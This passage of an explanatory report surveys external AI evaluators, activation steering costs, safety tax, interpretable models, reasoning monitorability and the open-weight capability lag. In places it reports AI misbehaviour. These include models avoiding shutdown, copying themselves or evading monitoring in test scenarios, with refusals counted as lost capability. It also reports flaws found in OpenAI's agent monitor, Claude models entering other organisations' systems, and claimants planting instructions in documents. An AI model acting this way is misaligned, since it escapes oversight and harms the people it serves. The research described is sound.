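| Length | Six people for four months | – | – | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
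| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Some findings as work proceeds | – | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo gets some information from each of the stages it proposed in July, including the record of how OpenAI intervened in training. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold evidence merely because it is unfavourable.

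Only Goodfire's task explicitly concerns activations. That may not matter much, since interpretability tools gave mixed results in experiments with planted faults, and checking the training data worked well in one of them. The narrow scopes are more worrying. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

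Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages on Slack. These restrictions make it harder for assessors to discover problems by accident, which is much of the reason for having them inside the company. An assessor can't request a document about a problem they don't know exists, but might come across two engineers complaining about it.

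Apollo's terms also make it harder for employees to raise concerns. If the assessors are contacted by someone OpenAI hasn't approved, they have to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who wanted to report something in confidence would probably give up at that point.

thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which it considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. It also quotes Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI. In his last week there, Balesni watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all when Altman had already made his promise, and nobody had a good answer.

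OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. This partly answers the complaint about staff, but not the one about Slack. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with small pilots, but it doesn't explain why the company promised employee-like access two months earlier. The reply gives no date for providing that access.

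### Who decides what the public learns

Assessors can learn a lot that they aren't allowed to publish. Two METR and Redwood projects at OpenAI overlapped in the summer of 2026 but had quite different publication terms. The report on one of them, the Hugging Face investigation, says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". That statement lets readers judge roughly how far to trust the published version.

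The other was a study of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators could not independently say what it had removed. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither nonprofit has verified this.

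Apollo negotiated somewhat better terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the omission affects the conclusion. The rule is stricter for what OpenAI employees say in conversation, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

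Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive material, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Apollo's terms are fairly close to this proposal, but Transluce's are not if they prevent it from publishing any results about internal models.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because an assessor might later work for a competitor and can't be made to forget how an algorithm works. A court can also demand an assessor's records, as when one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before assessors can join a competitor, similar to the one-year limit on some American bank examiners. Such measures would address leaks to rivals, but concern about those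 leaks doesn't justify keeping unfavourable findings from the public.

Payment and business ties can also affect assessors' independence. By early October 2026 Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work (described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic says the evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against significant commercial ties of this sort.

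Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for access, reporting and funding. It was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, and METR was investigating incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Self-funded assessors avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that the Hugging Face investigators were unpaid. But an unpaid assessor still needs the developer's permission to return, and so has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel.

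Goodfire's position at OpenAI is ambiguous too. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Such work could well make models safer, but a customer should give it less weight as an independent check.

### What a customer gains

Embedded assessors could help an insurer that uses a hosted model to decide claims. If Apollo found that OpenAI's training had rewarded models for hiding mistakes, the insurer could add human checks or change supplier. It could not have learned this from an ordinary account or a downloaded copy of the weights. An insurer that wants both operator control and evidence about training would need an open-weight developer that also admits assessors or publishes its training records.

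OpenAI says that its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. They don't cover the answers that customers receive, so the assessors would be no help with the householder's rejected claim, where the answer in question was given in March. The routing and caching faults that operators have reported would also fall outside the assessments' scope.

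Any findings will also become outdated quickly. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with periodic reviews only as a temporary substitute, because developers constantly change their models, permissions and monitoring. The Apollo project lasts four months and the Transluce project six weeks, so an insurer reading their reports a year later would know little about the system it was using by then.

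A host that had kept the old version could let assessors rerun a disputed insurance claim. The assessors could then tell the ombudsman whether a hidden instruction or filter had affected the rejection, without revealing the instruction or filter itself. The reported terms of OpenAI's agreements include no such arrangement, so for now an insurer would have to negotiate one in its own contract before the claim arrives.

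## Experiments on what steering and transparency cost in capability

Correcting a fault in a model means changing how it behaves, which may make it worse at other work. How much worse depends partly on how steerable the model is. In the experiments below, researchers use "controllable" to mean steerable, regardless of who runs the model.

### Gain and loss

Suppose the insurer's assistant is too ready to agree with whatever a claimant writes. An engineer intervenes with strength $a$, where zero leaves the model as it was. Let $B(a)$ be the share of test claims in which the assistant keeps to the evidence, and $A(a)$ its accuracy on work that shouldn't change, such as adding up repair bills. The gain and the loss are

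$$G(a) = B(a) - B(0) \qquad L(a) = A(0) - A(a)$$

Each strength gives one gain and one loss, which the engineer can plot against each other. If one setting gains 20 points and loses 1, and a stronger one gains 25 and loses 8, the insurer would probably choose the weaker setting. One method is better than another if it gains more for the same loss.

The trade-off is easiest to study in activation steering, where the strength is a single number. Researchers run the model on texts that show the target behaviour and on texts that don't, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector $v$. While the model answers, they add a multiple of $v$ to the layer's activations $h$:

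$$h' = h + a v$$

The auditing experiments used the same operation to make models confess to planted faults. Another version uses a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in the activations and holds that feature at a chosen value. Anthropic demonstrated this on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Both versions require access to activations, so customers of a hosted model can use them only if the host offers them.

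### Why stronger steering does more damage

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the effect of steering strength $a$ for a simplified language model. The model has learned its training data perfectly, and each concept is a separate set of tokens. Steering adds $aM$ to each token's score, plus a constant shared by all tokens, where $M$ measures how much more likely the token is in texts about the target concept than in the comparison texts. As $a$ grows, the total probability of the target concept's tokens rises along an S-shaped curve.

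They measured the damage by cross-entropy, the average surprisal that the model gives to real text. For small $a$, it increases by

$$\Delta \text{CE}(a) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} V a^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of $M$ among the tokens that could come next, averaged over contexts. There is no term in $a$ alone because training has already brought the loss to its minimum, where a small step in any direction changes it very little. The gain has no such flat point and starts out roughly proportional to $a$. Halving a small $a$ therefore halves the gain but cuts the damage to about a quarter, which is why mild steering can be cheap.

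At high steering strengths, the model stops responding to the prompt. A transformer rescales its activations before choosing a token, so their direction matters more than their size. When $a$ is very large, the activations point almost entirely along $v$ whatever the user wrote, so an assistant would give every claimant much the same answer. In models steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

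Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models. In all of them, cross-entropy rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. The target concept mostly followed the S-shaped curve, although some models produced punctuation instead at certain strengths. The researchers conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This conclusion is about average prediction of ordinary text, so steering could still improve a model on a particular task.

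Other researchers have studied how steering reduces capability in real models. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that large shifts push activations outside the region that the model learned to handle in training, so the later layers process them incorrectly. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies steering inside attention, the part of a model that selects which earlier tokens to use. It finds that steering redirects attention to different tokens, attributes the loss of capability to this redirection, and proposes a correction. Both explanations could be right, since the second concerns only steering inside attention.

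### Steering within a loss budget

An engineer can decide in advance how much capability loss to accept. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested this approach on four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. Raj tried to increase and to reduce each behaviour, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then the strength that gave the largest gain while keeping the loss within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks. To allow for sampling error, the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval had to stay within the budget on every benchmark. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions.

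| Loss budget | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that kept both the gain and the budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

On average, steering moved the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points, both on the questions used to choose the settings and on new ones. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. At the tightest budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but most of them failed the test for capability loss. Raj acknowledges that some of those failures may come from sampling error, because a benchmark of about 1,500 questions can't measure a one-point loss very precisely.

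Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points even when losses on three other benchmarks stayed within the three-point budget. This estimate is rough because the test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. But it suggests that an insurer should measure the loss on its own work, including calculations.

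Results also changed when the models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour in question. The flattery score moved as intended, from 2.29 before steering to 1.35 after steering against flattery and 2.77 after steering towards it. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. The test used only 24 prompts per behaviour, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. Still, an engineer who relied on the multiple-choice results might have installed a correction for hallucination that made it slightly worse.

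### Themes, style and exact wording

The cost of steering also depends on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three levels of detail on open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the broadest level, an answer had to express a theme, such as enthusiasm. At the middle level, it had to do so in a certain manner, for example with celebratory emphasis. The narrowest level required exact wording, such as the word "hooray".

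They compared prompts with three kinds of activation steering. DiffMean subtracts one average from another, as described above. PCA uses the direction along which the activations vary most, and RePS trains the vector on pairs of good and bad answers. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. Xu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean,

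$$\text{HM} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which stays low if any one of them is low. An answer full of enthusiasm that ignores the question therefore scores badly. The table gives the average over three models and three kinds of target (personality, sentiment and features of language).

| Method | Theme | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
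| Instruction with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad themes, the two better activation methods did about as well as a plain instruction, usually with little harm to the rest of the answer. Average scores for style were close to those for themes, but individual answers showed a trade-off that is not visible in the averages. Some followed the user's instruction but missed the required style, while others adopted the style but neglected the instruction or became less fluent.

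Exact wording was much harder to get with activation steering. Steering more strongly often made the answers worse in other ways without producing the required words. One likely reason is that a steering vector averages over many texts and raises the probability of many related words, whereas this task needs one particular phrase in the right place.

Prompting did best overall, and any customer of a hosted model can write a prompt. An insurer, for example, doesn't need the weights to make its assistant cite a policy clause in a fixed form. But prompts have side effects too, as Anthropic found with its instruction to be brief. These tests covered only single questions with one target at a time, while an insurer's prompt may contain dozens of requirements.

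### The safety tax in reasoning models

Developers often change a model's behaviour by further training, which is harder to reverse than a prompt. When they train a model to be safer and it gets worse at reasoning, researchers call the loss a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition. If $J(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the tax is

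$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

Safety training can substantially reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes models that became less safe after training in reasoning. Further training on examples of refusals restored their safety but reduced reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in one 32-billion-parameter model and 14.64 in another. A different set of safety examples reduced accuracy less but also restored safety less effectively.

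Much of this loss may occur because the training examples differ in style from the reasoning the model would produce itself. Developers often take the examples from another model or from people. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting them to resemble the model's own output. This improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% and 21.2% compared with ordinary training on two datasets, while maintaining safety. The model's reasoning worsened more when the examples were further from its own style. If that pattern holds generally, a model can learn to refuse dangerous requests without becoming much worse at mathematics.

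*SAVeR²* first trains the model briefly on examples of safety reasoning. The model then trains on problems of moderate difficulty, with program-verifiable rewards for both safety and general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that the methods it reviews reduce how much capability safety training removes, but a slight loss remains.

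To measure how much capability safety training removes, someone needs the model from before that training, and hosts rarely offer it. An insurer that trains an open-weight model itself can keep the original weights and run both versions on the same claims. Operator control helps here mainly by letting the operator measure the capability lost to steering.

### Models built to be readable

Prompts and safety training change what a model does, but they don't make its internals easier to follow. Some developers try to design models whose internals people can understand from the start, though such models may need more computing to reach the same ability.

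In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could without letting performance fall below a set level. The part that remained was the circuit for that task.

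The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type, so the model can close the quoted text correctly.

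Reading another circuit helped the researchers predict a failure. The circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The average gets diluted as the text grows, so the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. An auditor of an insurer's model would want this kind of result, where knowing the mechanism reveals a fault before a claimant encounters it.

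The loss in capability is large. With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits simpler and the model less capable. Making the model larger improved the trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than in the models that insurers would use. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Reading the circuits is also slow. Each of the three they examined by hand took about a day of a researcher's work.

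A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. OpenAI has also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a mapping between their activations, hoping to use the readable sparse model to explain the more capable ordinary one. If that works at scale, developers wouldn't have to give up any capability, but the results so far are preliminary.

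Another design, the concept bottleneck, first converts the input into scores for named concepts that people understand, then uses only those scores to produce the output. People can see which concepts affected the output and can change a score to test its effect. But if the list of concepts leaves out something useful, the model loses that information. For example, a claims model with no concept for old staining couldn't use the plumber's note. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict bottlenecks often reduce accuracy for this reason.

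The company Guide Labs says it has largely avoided this loss. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) say they built a concept model of that size "without sacrificing performance". A later technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a vocabulary of over 100,000 concepts, which should leave fewer gaps than a short list. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the released model scores higher on average than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, despite being trained with less compute.

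This is weak evidence that readability doesn't reduce capability. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing data and training small models. A model trained with modern methods could beat it even if readability reduced that model's capability considerably. A fair test would compare the readable model with an ordinary one trained on the same data with the same amount of computing.

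There is also some doubt about how much the concepts explain. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, so up to 16% comes from elsewhere. A commenter in a forum thread on *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. An auditor could test this by switching off a concept and seeing whether the answer changes. If the assistant rejects a claim and lists "gradual leak" as the main concept, switching it off should make rejection less likely.

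### Control as models grow

Steering might still get harder as models become more capable, as some safety researchers expect. A more capable system might find ways around its instructions, or pursue its own aims and resist correction. The available experiments compare fairly small models of different sizes, so they can test only part of this worry.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a conversation as a control system whose inputs are the user's requests. In one experiment, they asked models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and a separate program scored each story's formality. They distinguish coverage from calibration. Coverage is the share of formality levels that the user can reach from at least 90% of opening conversations. Calibration is how close the story comes to the level requested.

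Their method estimates coverage from a limited number of requests, using the same arithmetic as for a clean run of tests. If each of $N$ possible outcomes has probability $p$ or more, the chance that $m$ random requests miss any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the researcher needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

and at least $N$ requests in any case. With ten levels of formality, 104 requests are enough for 95% confidence of seeing every level that occurs at least 5% of the time. The guarantee applies to one opening conversation and to the kind of request sampled, so it says nothing about requests worded differently.

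In the Qwen family, coverage rose steadily from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Calibration also improved, but levelled off between 4 and 8 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model still had an average error of about 0.25. Cheng and colleagues point out that random formality would give an error of 0.33. A model that ignored the request and always wrote at a formality of 0.5 would also score 0.25, although its coverage would be far worse.

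How the user asked seems to have mattered more than model size. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model covered every level, with a median error of 0.09, when it had five examples and corrections over five turns. Corrections often made models overshoot the requested level instead of settling on it, and in two of the three models tested this was more noticeable when they also had examples. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, never covered every level.

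*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) treats the link between capability and steerability as an open question and examines more worrying behaviour, using 76 scenarios in which a model might avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. Hoscilowicz added a short text to each prompt that either encouraged or forbade such behaviour, then measured the difference in how often the model showed it. A larger difference means that the text had more influence.

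For the Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions, the gap grew from 68 percentage points at 4 billion parameters to 79 at 30 billion. It shrank from 42 to 35 in models without that training and from 72 to 69 in models trained for long reasoning. Each scenario counts for about 1.3 points, so the 3-point drop could easily be chance. Training models to follow instructions clearly affected steerability more than size did.

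Part of the larger model's good behaviour came from refusing. When the text forbade misconduct, the 30-billion-parameter instruction model showed the unwanted behaviour in 2.8% of scenarios but refused 19.7% of them, while the smaller model refused 5.6%. An insurer whose assistant declined a fifth of its cases would have to pay people to handle them, so refusals should also count as a loss of capability.

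A large gap has a drawback, because the model that obeyed a sentence forbidding misconduct also obeyed one encouraging it in 82% of scenarios. Hoscilowicz distinguishes steering by the people responsible for a model from steering by attackers, and observes that what helps one group tends to help the other. The problem is worse with open weights, since anyone can train the refusals out of a downloaded copy. Developers could try to remove dangerous knowledge or make the weights hard to retrain, but neither method is reliable yet. An insurer that keeps its own copy secure faces little risk of strangers retraining it, but a claimant could still hide an instruction to approve the claim in a document that the assistant reads.

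### Reasoning that people can follow

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are easier to control, because monitorability is a different property. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines it as whether someone can use a model's written reasoning to tell if the model is taking dangerous actions. The model therefore has to write down the relevant reasoning in a form that a person or another model can understand. A model could obey every request about formality and still write reasoning that nobody can follow, or reach its answer without writing any reasoning.

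Following instructions well could make a model harder to monitor, because a model that can leave a topic out of its reasoning when told to may also be able to do so at other times. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares how well 12 models follow instructions about their reasoning with how well a monitor can detect influences on their answers, such as a planted hint. The relationship varies with the instruction and the test, so how well a model follows these instructions doesn't reliably predict whether its reasoning will be useful to a monitor.

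Keeping reasoning readable can also require more computing. Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, get similar ability and see more of how the model reached its answers. The smaller model would use more computing in total, so its answers would cost more and take longer.

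The experiments on size also stop at 14 and 30 billion parameters, far below the largest models in service. Control of formality improved in that range but could still decline in larger models. One leading model is harder to monitor, but that doesn't mean it follows instructions less well. An organisation that wants a model to follow instructions and be easy to monitor has to test for each separately.

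An insurer that hosts an open-weight model can save all of the model's written reasoning, while a customer using a provider's hosted model may receive only a summary. But *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* distinguishes readable reasoning from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its answer. Even if the assistant explained a rejection clearly, the insurer would have to rerun the claim with a different postcode to learn whether the postcode had affected the decision.

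## Measurements of the capability given up by holding the weights

An organisation that wants operator control has to choose among models whose weights it can hold, and the best of these are weaker than the best hosted models. Researchers often express the difference as the delay between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures were slightly smaller in its October 2025 report, at three months and about 7 points.

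### Months and points

Let $C(t)$ be the best score of any closed model released by date $t$, and $O(t)$ the best score of any open-weight model. The gap in points is

$$g(t) = C(t) - O(t)$$

and the lag is

$$\ell(t) = t - s$$

where $s$ is the first date on which a closed model scored at least $O(t)$. If a closed developer releases a much better model tomorrow, the gap in points jumps but the lag doesn't, because $s$ is already in the past. If nobody releases anything, the gap stays the same and the lag grows by a day each day.

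A lag measured in months can make the difference in capability look small. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, scored 51 on an index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But an insurer choosing a model at the time could also have used Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

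The lag is also sensitive to tiny differences in score. In Epoch's data, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, and GPT-5 had scored 150.00 eight months earlier. If GPT-5 had scored a tenth of a point lower, it would not have counted as a match, and the lag could have been months shorter. Epoch's confidence interval for GLM-5.1 runs from about 148 to 157.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, using a version of the Artificial Analysis scores that keeps one scale over time. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 by then led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no stronger open-weight model came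 out. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, so the lag behind developers' private models may be longer.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag of open models behind the frontier on the main Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take this projection seriously. Across 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed at just under five months for the whole period.

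Two models with similar lags can differ greatly in how useful they are to a buyer. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, from 2026, 95 days behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a lag of a few months doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

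### A new test and a wider gap

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced many of the tests in its index. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among models whose weights had been released or promised, with 46. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models was 12 points, compared with 3 on the old version.

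One possible reason is that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers. If open-weight developers had trained on public test questions more than their rivals, their models' scores would drop more on private ones. But Artificial Analysis also changed the tasks, giving more weight to long jobs that a model carries out with tools, and open-weight models may be worse at those. Since both changes came at once, the total scores can't separate the two explanations.

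The 12-point gap was calculated using a Moonshot model whose weights had not yet been released. An organisation that needed weights that day could have downloaded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3. 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that both scored 32. That was 26 points behind the leader and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot released its weights a week later, which cut the gap between the leader and the best downloadable model from 26 points to 12.

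However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on one programming test in the index, while Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, which was 18 points ahead overall, scored 25.7%. The difference is about three of the test's 132 tasks and could be chance, but an overall score is still a poor guide to performance on a particular job.

The ratio of two such scores does not show what share of the leading model's work another model can do, because the zero point of each scale is arbitrary. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 79% as much as the leader on the October index and 92% as much on the scale Raschka used. An article carried by The Indian Express also compares models by percentage, citing Jerry Tang, whose company sells access to AI models, for the claim that some Chinese open models are 80% to 90% as powerful as those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

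### Larger lags on some tasks

Open-weight models have usually been further behind on computer security. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it.

AISI also let models attack simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks security skills or the ability to keep to a long plan.

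AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. However, it warns that open-weight models might not reproduce the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Later results suggest this warning was justified. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi's overall security skill comes from one benchmark with 41 tasks.

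Estimates can differ even for one model. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older on short tasks but did worse than one seven months older on the network attack. CAISI put it about eight months behind on a broader set of benchmarks. The table also includes two later results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Ability tested | Source and date | Open-weight models | Lag |
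|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| General | CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General, American models only | Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Short security tasks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
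| Security | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best tested | About 7 months |

The tests may slightly exaggerate the lag, because AISI did not tune its method for open-weight models and ran them through third-party hosts. The audits of hosted Llama models showed that a host's copy can behave differently from the published weights.

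An organisation's restrictions can increase the lag. In December, excluding Chinese models increased it from three months to about six. An organisation that can't afford large servers may be even further behind, since Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the frontier.

### AT&T's switch

Many jobs can be done without the strongest model. AT&T's data chief, Andy Markus, said that open models made up 20% of the company's AI use by May 2026 and 40% by September. Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* puts the share at 25% in August and reports that Markus expects it to reach 70% to 80% eventually. AT&T uses open models for all its summaries and analysis of customer service calls. It also trained one, OTel, on telecommunications data to help find the causes of network faults.

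The reported savings vary:

- PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) gives up to 56% on programming and some other tasks.
- Mint gives 80% to 90% in certain applications.
- The Indian Express gives up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year.

Moving 40% of the work can't alone explain the last figure. If every token had cost the same, the bill would have fallen by only 40%, even if open models were free. Either the work that moved was unusually expensive, AT&T also switched to cheaper closed models, or the figure describes AT&T's best case.

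AT&T built a router that sends each request to the cheapest model predicted to do the job well. AT&T says this doesn't compromise quality, but these reports give no measurement of the quality lost. TelecomTV's *AT&T unveils new open telco AI model* reports that an industry body calls the latest version of OTel the best of its kind, but the body worked with AT&T on OTel, so this is hardly an independent test.

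AT&T still uses closed models. Holmes, in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*, reports that the company plans to hold employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat. Its experience therefore shows that a large company can divide its work between open and closed models, but not that open models can do all of it.

The router also complicates audits because it can change models partway through a conversation. To explain an answer, AT&T would need to know which model wrote each turn. AT&T runs the router, so it can record this, but it can replay only the turns written by models whose weights it holds.

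### Measuring the gap on one job

Results from other specialised fields are encouraging but come with similar doubts. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. The chief executive of DevRev, which sells customer support software, says that open and closed models are almost equally accurate on business tasks, but the claim is based on a benchmark that DevRev created (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

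An insurer would learn more by giving both models a sample of its own settled claims. Experienced staff would first have to agree on the right decisions, and if the insurer had trained the open-weight model on past claims, it would have to leave those out of the test. Suppose that out of $n$ claims, only the hosted model is right on $b$ and only the open-weight model is right on $c$. The estimated loss in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

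$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

With 1,000 claims, $b = 50$ and $c = 30$, the loss is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9 and a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 3.8 points. At 200,000 claims a year, a loss of 2 points means 4,000 more wrong decisions. The true number could be from about 500 to 7,500, so the insurer would want a larger sample before choosing.

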